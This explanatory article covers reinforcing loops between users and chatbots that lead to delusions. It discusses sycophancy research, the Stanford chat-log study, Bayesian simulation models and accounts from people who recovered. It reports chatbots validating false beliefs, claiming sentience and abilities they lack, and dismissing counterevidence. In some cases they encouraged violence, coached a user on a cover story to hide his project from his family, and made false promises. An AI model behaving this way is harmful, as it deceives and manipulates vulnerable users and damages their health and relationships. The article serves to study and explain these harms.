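# How other people and other AI systems can interrupt harmful loops between users and chatbots

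## What a reinforcing loop with a chatbot is

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which has learned statistical patterns from a vast body of text and builds each reply by predicting what is likely to come next. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, mostly for work, study and everyday tasks. Some of them drift into a reinforcing loop, a long conversation in which user and chatbot each respond to the other in ways that strengthen the same harmful belief, feeling or habit. When the loop leaves the user highly confident of something false and far-fetched, many researchers and many people who have been through it call it a delusional spiral. Relatives, clinicians, former users and other AI systems can try to break a loop from outside, and what they can do depends a good deal on how the loop works.

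In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot late one evening whether gravity might be a kind of vibration. The chatbot praises the question and restates it in the vocabulary of physics. His hunch now looks like a theory, so he asks whether anyone has proposed it before. The chatbot replies that his framework appears to be original and suggests a name for it. He asks what someone could build with it and gets a list of propulsion systems. Around two in the morning he asks whether he should tell someone, and the chatbot offers to draft a letter to a space agency. Each step is small. The chatbot takes each of his messages a little further, and he treats each reply as settled when he writes his next message.

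The chatbot contributes sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and validate the user regardless of the truth. The man may end up with a delusion, a false belief that he holds with strong conviction despite clear evidence against it, and that his culture or religion does not explain. Insight, the ability to recognise that a belief or experience may be a product of illness or error, could hold him back. So could reality testing, which means checking the belief against evidence that does not depend on the belief being true. Asking the same chatbot whether the theory is real is a poor substitute for reality testing, because the model bases its answer on a conversation that already treats the theory as fact. He would get a better check from a physicist and, within limits, might get one from the same model in a fresh context. This is a new chat with no earlier messages, stored memory or personal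 instructions, where the model has only what the user now supplies.

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) describe how the loop usually develops. The user starts with something mundane and comes to trust the chatbot because it is useful. The conversation then moves to personal, philosophical or health matters, more readily if the user is lonely or under stress. People fear judgement less from a machine, so they share odd ideas that they would keep from a friend, and many start to relate to the chatbot as if it were sentient. Language models also make up plausible statements (known as hallucination), which add confident detail to whatever the user has begun to suspect. Lost sleep and long sessions alone also contribute. Olisaeloka and colleagues present this mechanism as provisional, based on press accounts, case reports and early clinical data.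 They also allow that an existing illness may drive the heavy use, which then makes the illness worse. Formal models of the loop also exist, but they describe simulated users.

False beliefs are the best-documented content of these loops. In one of the best-known cases, Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had opened ChatGPT for his son's assignment, became convinced over three weeks that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Dependence can follow the same pattern. The user confides, the chatbot responds warmly, and other company comes to seem like more effort for less return. *Исследование* (2026), a Russian news report, covers an analysis in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, who describe an attachment resembling addiction. They say simulated empathy creates a lopsided relationship, in which the user discloses and the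 system responds without any vulnerability or accountability. The evidence for grievance is thinner. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention stalking, harassment and domestic abuse that grew out of romantic and paranoid delusions, but they rely on press reporting for these cases.

### Product features that feed the loop

Sycophancy is largely a by-product of training. After a model has learned from text, its developer usually tunes it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare replies and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. People tend to like being agreed with. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did, including in potentially harmful scenarios. Commercial interest also favours sycophancy, since users keep using a product they feel attached to. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens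 ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes OpenAI as caught between psychological safety and the pressure to turn users into paying customers. The Decoder reported that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 counted "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors.

The length of a conversation matters because the model works from the text so far. After three hundred messages about a suppressed discovery, most of that text is about the discovery, and the model wrote much of it. In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, John Torous, a Harvard Medical School psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, names conversations of thousands of messages as a risk factor, along with ascribing sentience to the chatbot and, perhaps, talking to it by voice. But a model can also fail without a long conversation. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot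 responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a *JAMA Psychiatry* test in which all three versions of ChatGPT gave high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to messages with psychotic content. OpenAI has since claimed, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. But the company was testing its own product, and the test concerned self-harm and suicide, so it gives little guidance about delusions.

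Many chatbots have a memory that stores facts about the user and feeds them into later sessions, so a user who opens a new chat for a second opinion may get the same opinion again. Some people create this continuity themselves. One participant in the Stanford study discussed below had a chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality despite the product's safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another and kept refining it. The chatbot eventually told the participant that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

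A chatbot is also always available, whereas a friend who hears about the gravity theory at two in the morning will eventually need to sleep. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) reports that constant availability is the top reason young adults give for taking mental health questions to a chatbot, followed by feeling less judged than with people. In the same survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for this purpose at least once and 27% had done so within the past month, according to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026). The recent users were also 50% more likely than others to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have turned to family, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots simply replace other people. Most of these users are probably not in a reinforcing loop.

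### The Stanford chat logs

Much of what is known about the loop comes from people's memories and from journalism. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at the conversations themselves. Jared Moore of Stanford University and his co-authors obtained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some participants answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers read through logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or a chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing isolation or claiming to be sentient. They then had a version of Google's Gemini language model score the messages against the codes.

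Six chatbot behaviours occurred at least five times in every one of the 19 logs. The chatbots:

- affirmed or encouraged the user;
- summarised the user's own words back;
- attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas;
- claimed abilities that they did not have;
- talked of awakening, emergence and similar metaphysical themes;
- endorsed beliefs that were physically, logically or socially implausible.

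Claims of sentience and expressions of friendship reached the same threshold in 18 logs, dismissal of counterevidence in 16, and romantic interest in 14. One user showed the chatbot articles and acquaintances' opinions that cast doubt on its sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that the discovery had put them in danger.

In the average log, 65% of the chatbot's messages contained affirmation. Moore and colleagues put sycophancy of any kind at over 70% in their summary of the published version, though one passage of the preprint has over 80%. The chatbots endorsed delusional content in 29% of their messages, and users did so in 15.5% of theirs. These figures should be discounted somewhat because the automated system applied labels too readily. When human raters checked a sample, the majority confirmed 183 of 299 positive labels. They confirmed 13 of 14 labels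 for claims of sentience but only 4 of 13 for grand significance, so the figure of 37.5% for chatbot messages ascribing grand significance is probably much too high.

A more serious limit is that the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of untroubled users. These behaviours are not necessarily warning signs just because every participant encountered them. Many harmless conversations also contain praise and summaries, and Moore and colleagues say nobody should use their codes to classify a conversation as delusional.

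The sequence of messages gives better evidence of a loop than the totals do. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. To see which behaviours went with longer conversations, the researchers fitted a regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message carries the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

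Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the length of conversation remaining after a message with the code, divided by the length remaining after a message without it at the same relative point. This ratio was above two for romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot expressed it. Conversations continued more than 50% longer after claims of sentience, and claims of false abilities and of grand significance were also among the codes most strongly associated with length. The regression cannot show whether such messages keep people talking or whether people already absorbed in a conversation both talk longer and talk of love, though either may be true.

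Participants in the logs also expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases. It responded worse to the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%. Only two participants sent five or more of the violent messages, so these percentages describe how a few conversations went. One of the participants, whose loop combined grievance, romance and false belief, believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that its employees had to die. This user later died by suicide.

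Of the material that Moore and colleagues could trace to a specific model, 81% came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which became known for sycophancy. Another 11.8% came from its successor, GPT-5, which also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but the researchers had too little data to compare the two models.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers usually call such cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is broader than delusion and can also include hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and a loss of everyday functioning. In accounts of chatbot cases, hallucinations and thought disorder are much rarer than delusions. Moore and colleagues therefore prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues keep the popular term because clinicians and researchers already use it, but they call it provisional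 and note that it matches no existing diagnostic category.

Torous has a different complaint. When the press began to write about AI psychosis he expected a wave of patients in his clinic, and none came. In his view the label now sticks to any case in which AI plays any part at all, and press reports often lack the medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia, that a psychiatrist would want before blaming the chatbot. With Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, and Spencer Roux, who contributed a patient's perspective, he proposed sorting cases by the role that the AI plays in the delusion:

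- As a **catalyst**, the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. Torous regards this as the truest form of AI psychosis, very rare and very hard to prove.
- As an **amplifier**, it worsens symptoms in someone who already has a documented history. His example is a patient who manages an illness well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot costs her sleep and company.
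- As a **co-author**, it helps to develop a story that moves the user towards risky action. In 2021 a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin.
- As an **object**, it is what the delusion is about, for instance when someone believes that the chatbot has supernatural powers.

Real cases do not always fit one category. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that she had worked on language models herself and that the chatbot assured her she was not crazy. The chatbot seems to have been a catalyst, but she had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either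 of which could have contributed. Her clinicians used the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open.

For anyone trying to interrupt a loop, the chatbot's role matters more than the label. If the chatbot amplifies a belief or helps create it, ending or changing the conversation removes something that sustains the belief. If the chatbot is only the subject of the belief, this may achieve little. Torous gives the example of a person developing schizophrenia who attributes supernatural powers to a chatbot, and says the illness would probably continue without the chatbot.

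### How often it happens

The best clinical count so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of patients in mental health care from December 2022 to April 2026. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that they found 28 cases of AI psychosis among 215,712 patients, or 0.013%. The results appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026. The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* explains that the researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", discarded records without a primary diagnosis involving psychosis, and had three raters read the notes. This left 73 patients: the 28 cases, 17 whose dealings with AI were neutral, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.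 Technology has long supplied material for delusions, and a person can have delusions about AI without talking to a chatbot.

Of the 28 cases, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), a report in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ, gives the share as 17.6% among the neutral users and about 29% among those with delusions about AI alone. It also breaks the 28 cases down by Torous's roles. The raters judged the chatbot an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. Since 17 of the 28 people were first-episode patients and 18 were amplifier cases, at least seven must have been both. This is somewhat at odds with the typology, because Torous reserves the amplifier role for patients with a documented history. The raters presumably counted symptoms that had begun earlier in the same episode. That fits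 the explanation given by Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, who told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o. The researchers link this to the model's sycophancy, and they may be right, but chatbot use and clinicians' alertness to it were also growing over the same months. The study covers one hospital system, and its rating scheme has not been clinically validated.

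In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The two groups of users may overlap. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. From that number, The Decoder calculated that the first group would include about 560,000 people a week and the second 1.2 million.

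These are people whose messages were flagged by a detector. Nobody examined them, and the estimate does not distinguish people whom the chatbot made worse from people who were already ill and happened to mention it. OpenAI warns that detecting rare events produces false alarms. In a million people of whom 100 are ill, a test that is right 99 times in 100 finds 99 of the sick and wrongly flags 9,999 of the healthy. The company also said its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

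Hospital records, by contrast, undercount these cases. A Danish review of psychiatric notes found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm. Doctors there do not routinely ask about chatbots, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who co-wrote the review, calls the result "the tip of the iceberg" in PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. He and his colleagues accept that the notes cannot prove the chatbots caused the harm. A person who spends three weeks on a false theory and recovers without seeing a psychiatrist does not appear in these records, even if OpenAI's detector flagged the conversation.

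## Why the loop holds and what an outside view must supply

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who weighs every piece of evidence exactly as probability theory requires (an ideal Bayesian). The simulated user has none of the problems often used to explain delusional spirals, such as illness, loneliness or lost sleep. Many of these users still became almost certain of something false. No real people took part, so the work can show how a loop could hold but not how often this happens.

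### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

The simulated conversation concerns a single yes-or-no question. Chandra and colleagues use the example of whether vaccines are safe, and the truth is that they are. The user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in about 70% of such rounds.
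2. The chatbot privately gathers two pieces of evidence, such as two headlines from the day's news. Each headline points towards danger with probability 2/5, given that vaccines are safe. If they were dangerous, the probability would be 3/5.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. In an impartial round it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round it reports whatever most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, and it invents something if neither headline will do.
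4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The last step is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false. When the chatbot reports something that favours the false belief, the user calculates:

new odds = old odds × (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = old odds × 1.5

A report on the other side divides the odds by 1.5. The chatbot only tries to agree with her last message, not to convince her of anything. But her belief shapes what she says, which shapes the next report, which in turn shapes her belief.

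Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic rounds from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, because it required a very unlikely run of misleading headlines. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of rounds were sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every round was. In the other half, the user became certain of the truth, but only because of the opinion she happened to voice early on.

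They also tried a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level. So invented evidence is harmful, and more harmful when it follows the user's opinion.

### Why truthfulness and warnings fall short

In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, stopping the chatbot from making things up made spirals rarer. The chatbot could report only real headlines, but it chose which one. Spirals still increased with sycophancy, and the increase was significant even at 10% sycophancy.

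Under the model's parameters, a random headline favours the false belief 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of two headlines does so is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. A chatbot that looks for agreement can therefore support a mistaken user in 64% of rounds without lying. If it looks for agreement in more than about 42% of rounds, a user already convinced of the false belief will on average hear more true facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for this rate in leading models.

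Chandra and colleagues also tested warning the user. In this version, she knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot works but not how sycophantic this one is, so she estimates that along with the answer to her question. Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but they remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of rounds were sycophantic. Six supportive reports in a row may mean that the chatbot is flattering her or that she is right, and she has no other source to check against. When more than 60% of rounds were sycophantic, the flattery became obvious and spirals declined. Chandra and colleagues compare the result to a finding in economics that a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to gather can raise a judge's conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

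With both remedies together, spirals were still significantly more common than the baseline once sycophancy reached 20%. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that fabricated claims, probably because selective use of facts is statistically harder to detect than fabrication.

Two real cases give some support to the finding about warnings. Allan Brooks came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but kept spiralling. The same happened to Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed that he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. These cases are only anecdotes, and neither man reasoned like an ideal Bayesian.

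Chandra and colleagues treat their user as a best case, arguing that real people reason less well. But she begins undecided, and in that respect she is more vulnerable than most people. Someone who starts with a 1% belief in the false claim needs 23 more confirming than disconfirming reports to reach 99%, while she needs only 12. That person will also rarely voice the claim for the chatbot to agree with. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the number of spirals, though the pattern across conditions stays the same. Their two remedies are still useful because they reduce the number of people who need rescuing, but both leave the chatbot as the user's only source.

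### Two-way influence in real conversations

The idea that user and chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs is older than this model. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) called it bidirectional belief amplification in *Technological folie à deux*. In their account, a sycophantic chatbot agrees with a user who favours information that fits what she already thinks and mistakes fluent agreement for an independent opinion. Their title borrows the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison may be more a metaphor than a description, because the chatbot is not ill.

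Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea on simulated conversations. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, who suspected that colleagues had deliberately left her out of a lunch. A second copy played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive, and a third rated every message for paranoia. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in either speaker's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia, and a language model playing a worried employee may be swayed more easily than a person would. They present the simulations as a proof of concept and call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

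Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same pattern in the Stanford chat logs. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message gives a push to later messages, and the push fades with each turn. For the user's messages it has this form:

log-odds that the message is delusional = user's baseline + β₁ × (remaining push from the chatbot's messages) + β₂ × (remaining push from the user's own messages)

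A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Together, the two equations allow for four kinds of influence, since each speaker's messages can affect both the other's later messages and their own.

To test for a loop, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user and fitted the model again. This reduced model represents the sceptical view that the chatbot merely echoes a delusion that would have developed anyway. It fitted the logs much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). With so many messages, even a faint influence would be statistically significant, so the size and duration of each influence are more informative. In the table below, the first column of figures is calculated from the fitted averages, and the other two are as Mehta and colleagues report them. Turns and messages are those of the speaker being influenced.

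| Influence | One delusional message multiplies the odds for the next message by | Half-life of that push, in turns | Accumulated influence stays detectably raised for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.5 | 0.46 | 4 messages |
| Chatbot on user | 1.7 | 0.81 | 9 messages |
| User on self | 2.1 | 2.40 | 10 messages |
| Chatbot on itself | 2.6 | 2.52 | 17 messages |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but most of that effect is gone a turn later. The chatbot affects the user less at first, but its influence fades more slowly and exceeds the user's after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall. Averaged over all its messages, this added 1.09 to the log-odds of a delusional reply, roughly tripling the odds, while the other three influences added between 0.24 and 0.39. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to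 a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

The loop holds partly because of sycophancy, but also because a chatbot tends to stay consistent with its own earlier messages. A user who voices a doubt in the same chat is therefore arguing against all of them. Starting a new chat may not solve the problem. Mehta and colleagues assumed in their model that all influence returns to zero when a new conversation begins, but they did not measure whether it does, and it may not in a product with memory.

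The fit cannot prove that the chatbots caused anyone's delusions. It relies on Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past can. A hidden common cause can produce the same pattern. If a man is becoming manic over several nights, his messages will grow stranger, the chatbot's replies will grow stranger in response, and his next messages will be stranger still because he has not slept. An experiment could separate these explanations, but deliberately leading people into delusions would be unethical.

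The labels may also exaggerate short-term influence. The labelling model received the three preceding messages along with each message it labelled, so a delusional message may have made it more likely to label the next one delusional too. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. All 19 participants had already come to harm. Mehta and colleagues did not study what happened when a chatbot refused or corrected a delusion, so their results are of little use for judging how well a correction works. Still, the study is the best available evidence from real conversations that users and chatbots influence each other.

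### How strong an outside opinion has to be

Chandra and colleagues left other people out of their model, but its arithmetic is easy to extend to them by treating a second opinion as one more piece of evidence. The extension below is not theirs, and nobody has tested it on real users.

Suppose the man with the gravity theory from the earlier example starts undecided and receives 12 more messages for his theory than against it. His odds rise from 1 to 1.5¹², or about 130, which is a confidence of 99.2%. His sister then tells him the theory is wrong. If he barely trusts her judgement on physics, he might give her opinion the same weight as a single chatbot message. His odds would then fall by a factor of 1.5, leaving him 98.9% confident even if she is right.

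Her opinion would need to carry a factor of 130 to bring him back to 50%. If he thinks she would judge such a question correctly with probability *r*, whichever answer is true, her opinion carries a factor of *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). The factor of 1.5 corresponds to an *r* of 60%, and the factor of 130 to an *r* of 99.2%, so he has to trust her as much as he trusts the theory. Her expertise helps only to the extent that he recognises it. He may give less weight to a stranger with a doctorate than to an old friend who once taught him algebra.

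Several friends who disagree with him can change his mind when one cannot, provided each has reached an opinion separately. If he expects each of three friends to be right nine times out of ten, each one's disagreement carries a factor of 9, or 729 in all, and together they would reduce his confidence to about 15%. If two of them are repeating what the third told them, the three opinions are worth a single factor of 9, and an ideal reasoner who knew this would stay at 93.5%.

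Other people may not provide an outside view if they are in similar loops themselves. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) simulates a network of people who each talk to a chatbot and also adjust their beliefs towards those of their neighbours. Without intervention, the network stayed stuck in the false belief because the neighbours were in loops too. It escaped when a few well-connected people, called teachers, had access to accurate information and were immune to pressure from the rest. This result is also purely theoretical, and real friends may not be as immune to pressure as the simulation assumes. A forum full of people who claim similar discoveries would resemble the network without teachers.

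### Evidence the user's theory did not select

A source can also lose its independence if it chooses its evidence to suit the user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) make this point mathematically and then test it on people. Suppose that a user has some initial evidence *d*₀ and tells the chatbot her current hypothesis. The chatbot replies with a new example *d*₁ that it has drawn to fit that hypothesis. Averaged over many such users, the expected belief in any hypothesis *h* afterwards is exactly what it was before:

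E[p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = p(*h* | *d*₀)

As a group they have learned nothing. Each individual, however, keeps seeing examples that fit her own guess and grows more certain of it.

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play a game in which they had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something like "numbers that increase by two". Over three rounds, each participant stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. One group got the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, and another got a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic and validating. In the other three groups, the chatbot supplied sequences that confirmed the guess, sequences that contradicted it, or random even numbers from a list prepared in advance.

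With the ordinary chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. With the random sequences, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Participants using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using the one instructed to confirm every guess, 8.4% of whom found the rule.

When the chatbot deliberately contradicted players' guesses, 14.1% discovered the rule, about half the rate for random sequences. Batista and Griffiths did not set out to compare these two groups, so the difference needs to be replicated. It may be because a sequence chosen to contradict a guess still depends on the guess. For "increases by two" the chatbot might offer 2-8-14, which disproves that rule but suggests another wrong one, that the numbers rise in equal steps. Random sequences do not steer the player towards any particular theory. This suggests that someone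 in a loop may be better helped by a source that examines the question before hearing their answer.

The experiment took about five minutes and participants had nothing at stake, so it was very different from a situation where someone's belief has ended their marriage. About 70% of the people who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule, but their confidence dropped, which suggests that independent evidence may weaken a false belief well before it leads to a true one.

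### Why the chatbot has to stop talking for a while

Suppose the sister brings her brother back to 50% confidence in the theory. If he returns to the chatbot, twelve supportive messages in a row would undo her work. Under Chandra and colleagues' rules, a chatbot that validates everything would lead him back to 99% about half the time. That figure would be about 90% if she had left him at 69%, and about 3% if she had brought him down to 23%. Getting him somewhat below 50% therefore makes him much less likely to return to 99%.

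He may also take her objections to the chatbot, which may dismiss them, as some chatbots did in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. He then weighs her one opinion against a reply that explains it away, and against every reply after that. Pausing his conversations with the chatbot gives an outside view time to influence him.

The models disagree about whether a pause does any good by itself. In Chandra and colleagues' model a belief changes only when a message arrives, so a man who stops chatting at 99.2% stays at 99.2% until someone gives him a reason to move. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe belief as a quantity that drifts continuously under competing pressures:

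rate of change in log-odds = (feedback × current log-odds) − pull towards the user's usual view − force of outside evidence

The strength of the feedback is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery. When the feedback is weak, the pull towards the usual view is stronger and the user recovers without help. Above a threshold, the false belief becomes stable. A strong enough push from outside can still dislodge it, but after a small push the user returns to it, like a ball rolling back into a valley, so a friend who raises a mild doubt once a month may never make any progress.

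If the user stops chatting, the feedback in this equation disappears, only the pull towards the user's usual view remains, and the belief fades by itself. A person whose usual view already leans towards the delusion would not recover much. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Chandra and colleagues fitted their model to data from users, so their work gives no empirical basis for choosing between the two accounts. Mehta and colleagues measured half-lives in turns of conversation, so their results do not settle the matter, and a family cannot use them to work out whether a weekend away from the chatbot is long enough.

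## What people who came out say ended it

Six people have described in some detail how they stopped believing what a chatbot had told them, or in one case seemed to. One wrote his own account, and journalists reported the other five. The journalists sometimes read the chat logs too, but the explanation of what ended the belief comes mostly from the person who held it. These accounts can't measure how well an intervention works, but they can show which outside signals persuaded people and which ones the chatbot explained away.

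### A stranger with the same story

James, a married father from upstate New York who works in technology, had used ChatGPT since its release, mostly as he would have used Google. Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* dates the change to May 2025, when James began thought experiments with the chatbot about the nature of AI. By June he was trying to free what he called a "digital God". He spent $900 on a computer setup to get it away from OpenAI, according to KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

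His friends had little idea what he was doing, so none of them talked him out of it. He feared that OpenAI would shut the chatbot down if it found out, and ChatGPT gave him a cover story to use at home. It advised him to describe the project as "an Alexa that listens better", the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua reports.

Then James opened a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, the Canadian who had believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough. James was still convinced that his chatbot needed rescuing, but a few paragraphs in he recognised his own case. He sent the article to friends, who wrote back with messages like "Aw bro, that sucks". The article mentioned a support group, which he contacted and now helps to moderate.

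Chad Nicholls, a software engineer in Ohio and a father of four, asked ChatGPT for parenting advice in spring 2025 and ended up talking about his own childhood trauma. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, the chatbot told him that what he confided was teaching it empathy and that he had discovered a new way to train AI. He worked for six months on a free therapy chatbot based on this idea and withdrew from his family. Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* reports that, at the peak, he was talking to ChatGPT through a Bluetooth headset from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m.

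Nicholls's product failed whenever he tested it, but when he asked ChatGPT whether the project was real, it assured him that it was. The failures were good evidence, but he relied on ChatGPT, which had produced the theory, to explain them. He finally changed his mind after seeing a television report about Brooks, to whom ChatGPT had made very similar claims. Nicholls remembers thinking, "what are the odds?" He wrote to Brooks, who added him to the same support group.

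Both men learned that the chatbot made the same sort of claim to other people, though they learned nothing new about their own projects. This discovery can weaken a belief far more than an ordinary objection can. In Chandra and colleagues' arithmetic, a supportive message counts as evidence only if it would have been less likely had the belief been false. A chatbot that congratulates everyone on a unique discovery would have congratulated Nicholls either way, so each message should multiply the odds that he was right by 1, and six months of messages should leave those odds unchanged. This explanation fits both accounts, but nobody has tested it.

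A story about someone else probably has to closely match the user's own situation to interrupt the loop. Anthony Tan, a technology founder who ended up in hospital, had known about Sewell Setzer, a teenager who died by suicide after prolonged use of the companion app Character.AI. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan recalls that he saw no connection because his own use of AI was less emotional. He thinks a wider range of articles might have jolted him out of the loop.

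Even a close match can backfire. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that he gets as many emails from people still in a loop as from people like Nicholls. Those still in a loop assure him that he was never deluded and had been onto something. Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project, which runs the support group. He and Brooks report the most success with people who have already begun to doubt. Nicholls, whose tests had failed, fits that description better than James does.

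### A promise with a date on it

Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, already believed in past lives when ChatGPT began telling her about hers in April 2025, but she first thought the messages were crazy (Bond, 2026, *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*). Soon she was spending more than ten hours a day with the chatbot, which called itself Solara. It told her she would meet a soulmate she had known in 87 earlier lives. She repeatedly asked whether any of this was real, and the chatbot never retracted its claims.

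The chatbot told Small that she would meet her soulmate at a bench in a nature reserve near Santa Barbara, just before sunset on 27 April. She checked the spot beforehand and found no bench, so the chatbot moved the meeting to a beach a mile up the road. That evening she waited in the cold until half an hour after sunset, then went back to her car and asked what had happened. ChatGPT apologized in its ordinary voice and said the promise had not been true. But it soon returned to its Solara persona and said the soulmate was not ready, and Small went on believing for another four weeks.

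Nobody came to the second appointment either, at a Los Angeles bookshop at 3:14 p.m. on 24 May. When Small confronted the chatbot, it admitted that it had misled her twice, and this time it did not regain her trust. "That was the moment that my spiral ended," she told CBS News. She reread her conversations to see how they had taken this turn. She came across news stories about people with similar experiences only after that, and she worked through the episode with a therapist.

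One case cannot show why the second failure ended the loop when the first had not. Small may have run out of excuses she could accept. The chatbot's next messages may also have mattered. In April it apologised, then almost immediately replaced the apology with a new promise, whereas in May, in the exchange Bond quotes, it kept admitting fault.

Brooks told Harrison Dupré that spiritual delusions are harder to break than scientific ones, because a scientific claim can sometimes be proved wrong. Small's belief was spiritual, but it included a claim she could check by driving to a beach. When no one was at the bookshop, the chatbot could only make excuses. An unanswered appeal can have a similar effect. Brooks began to doubt when the officials he had contacted did not reply, although it took a second AI system to end his delusion.

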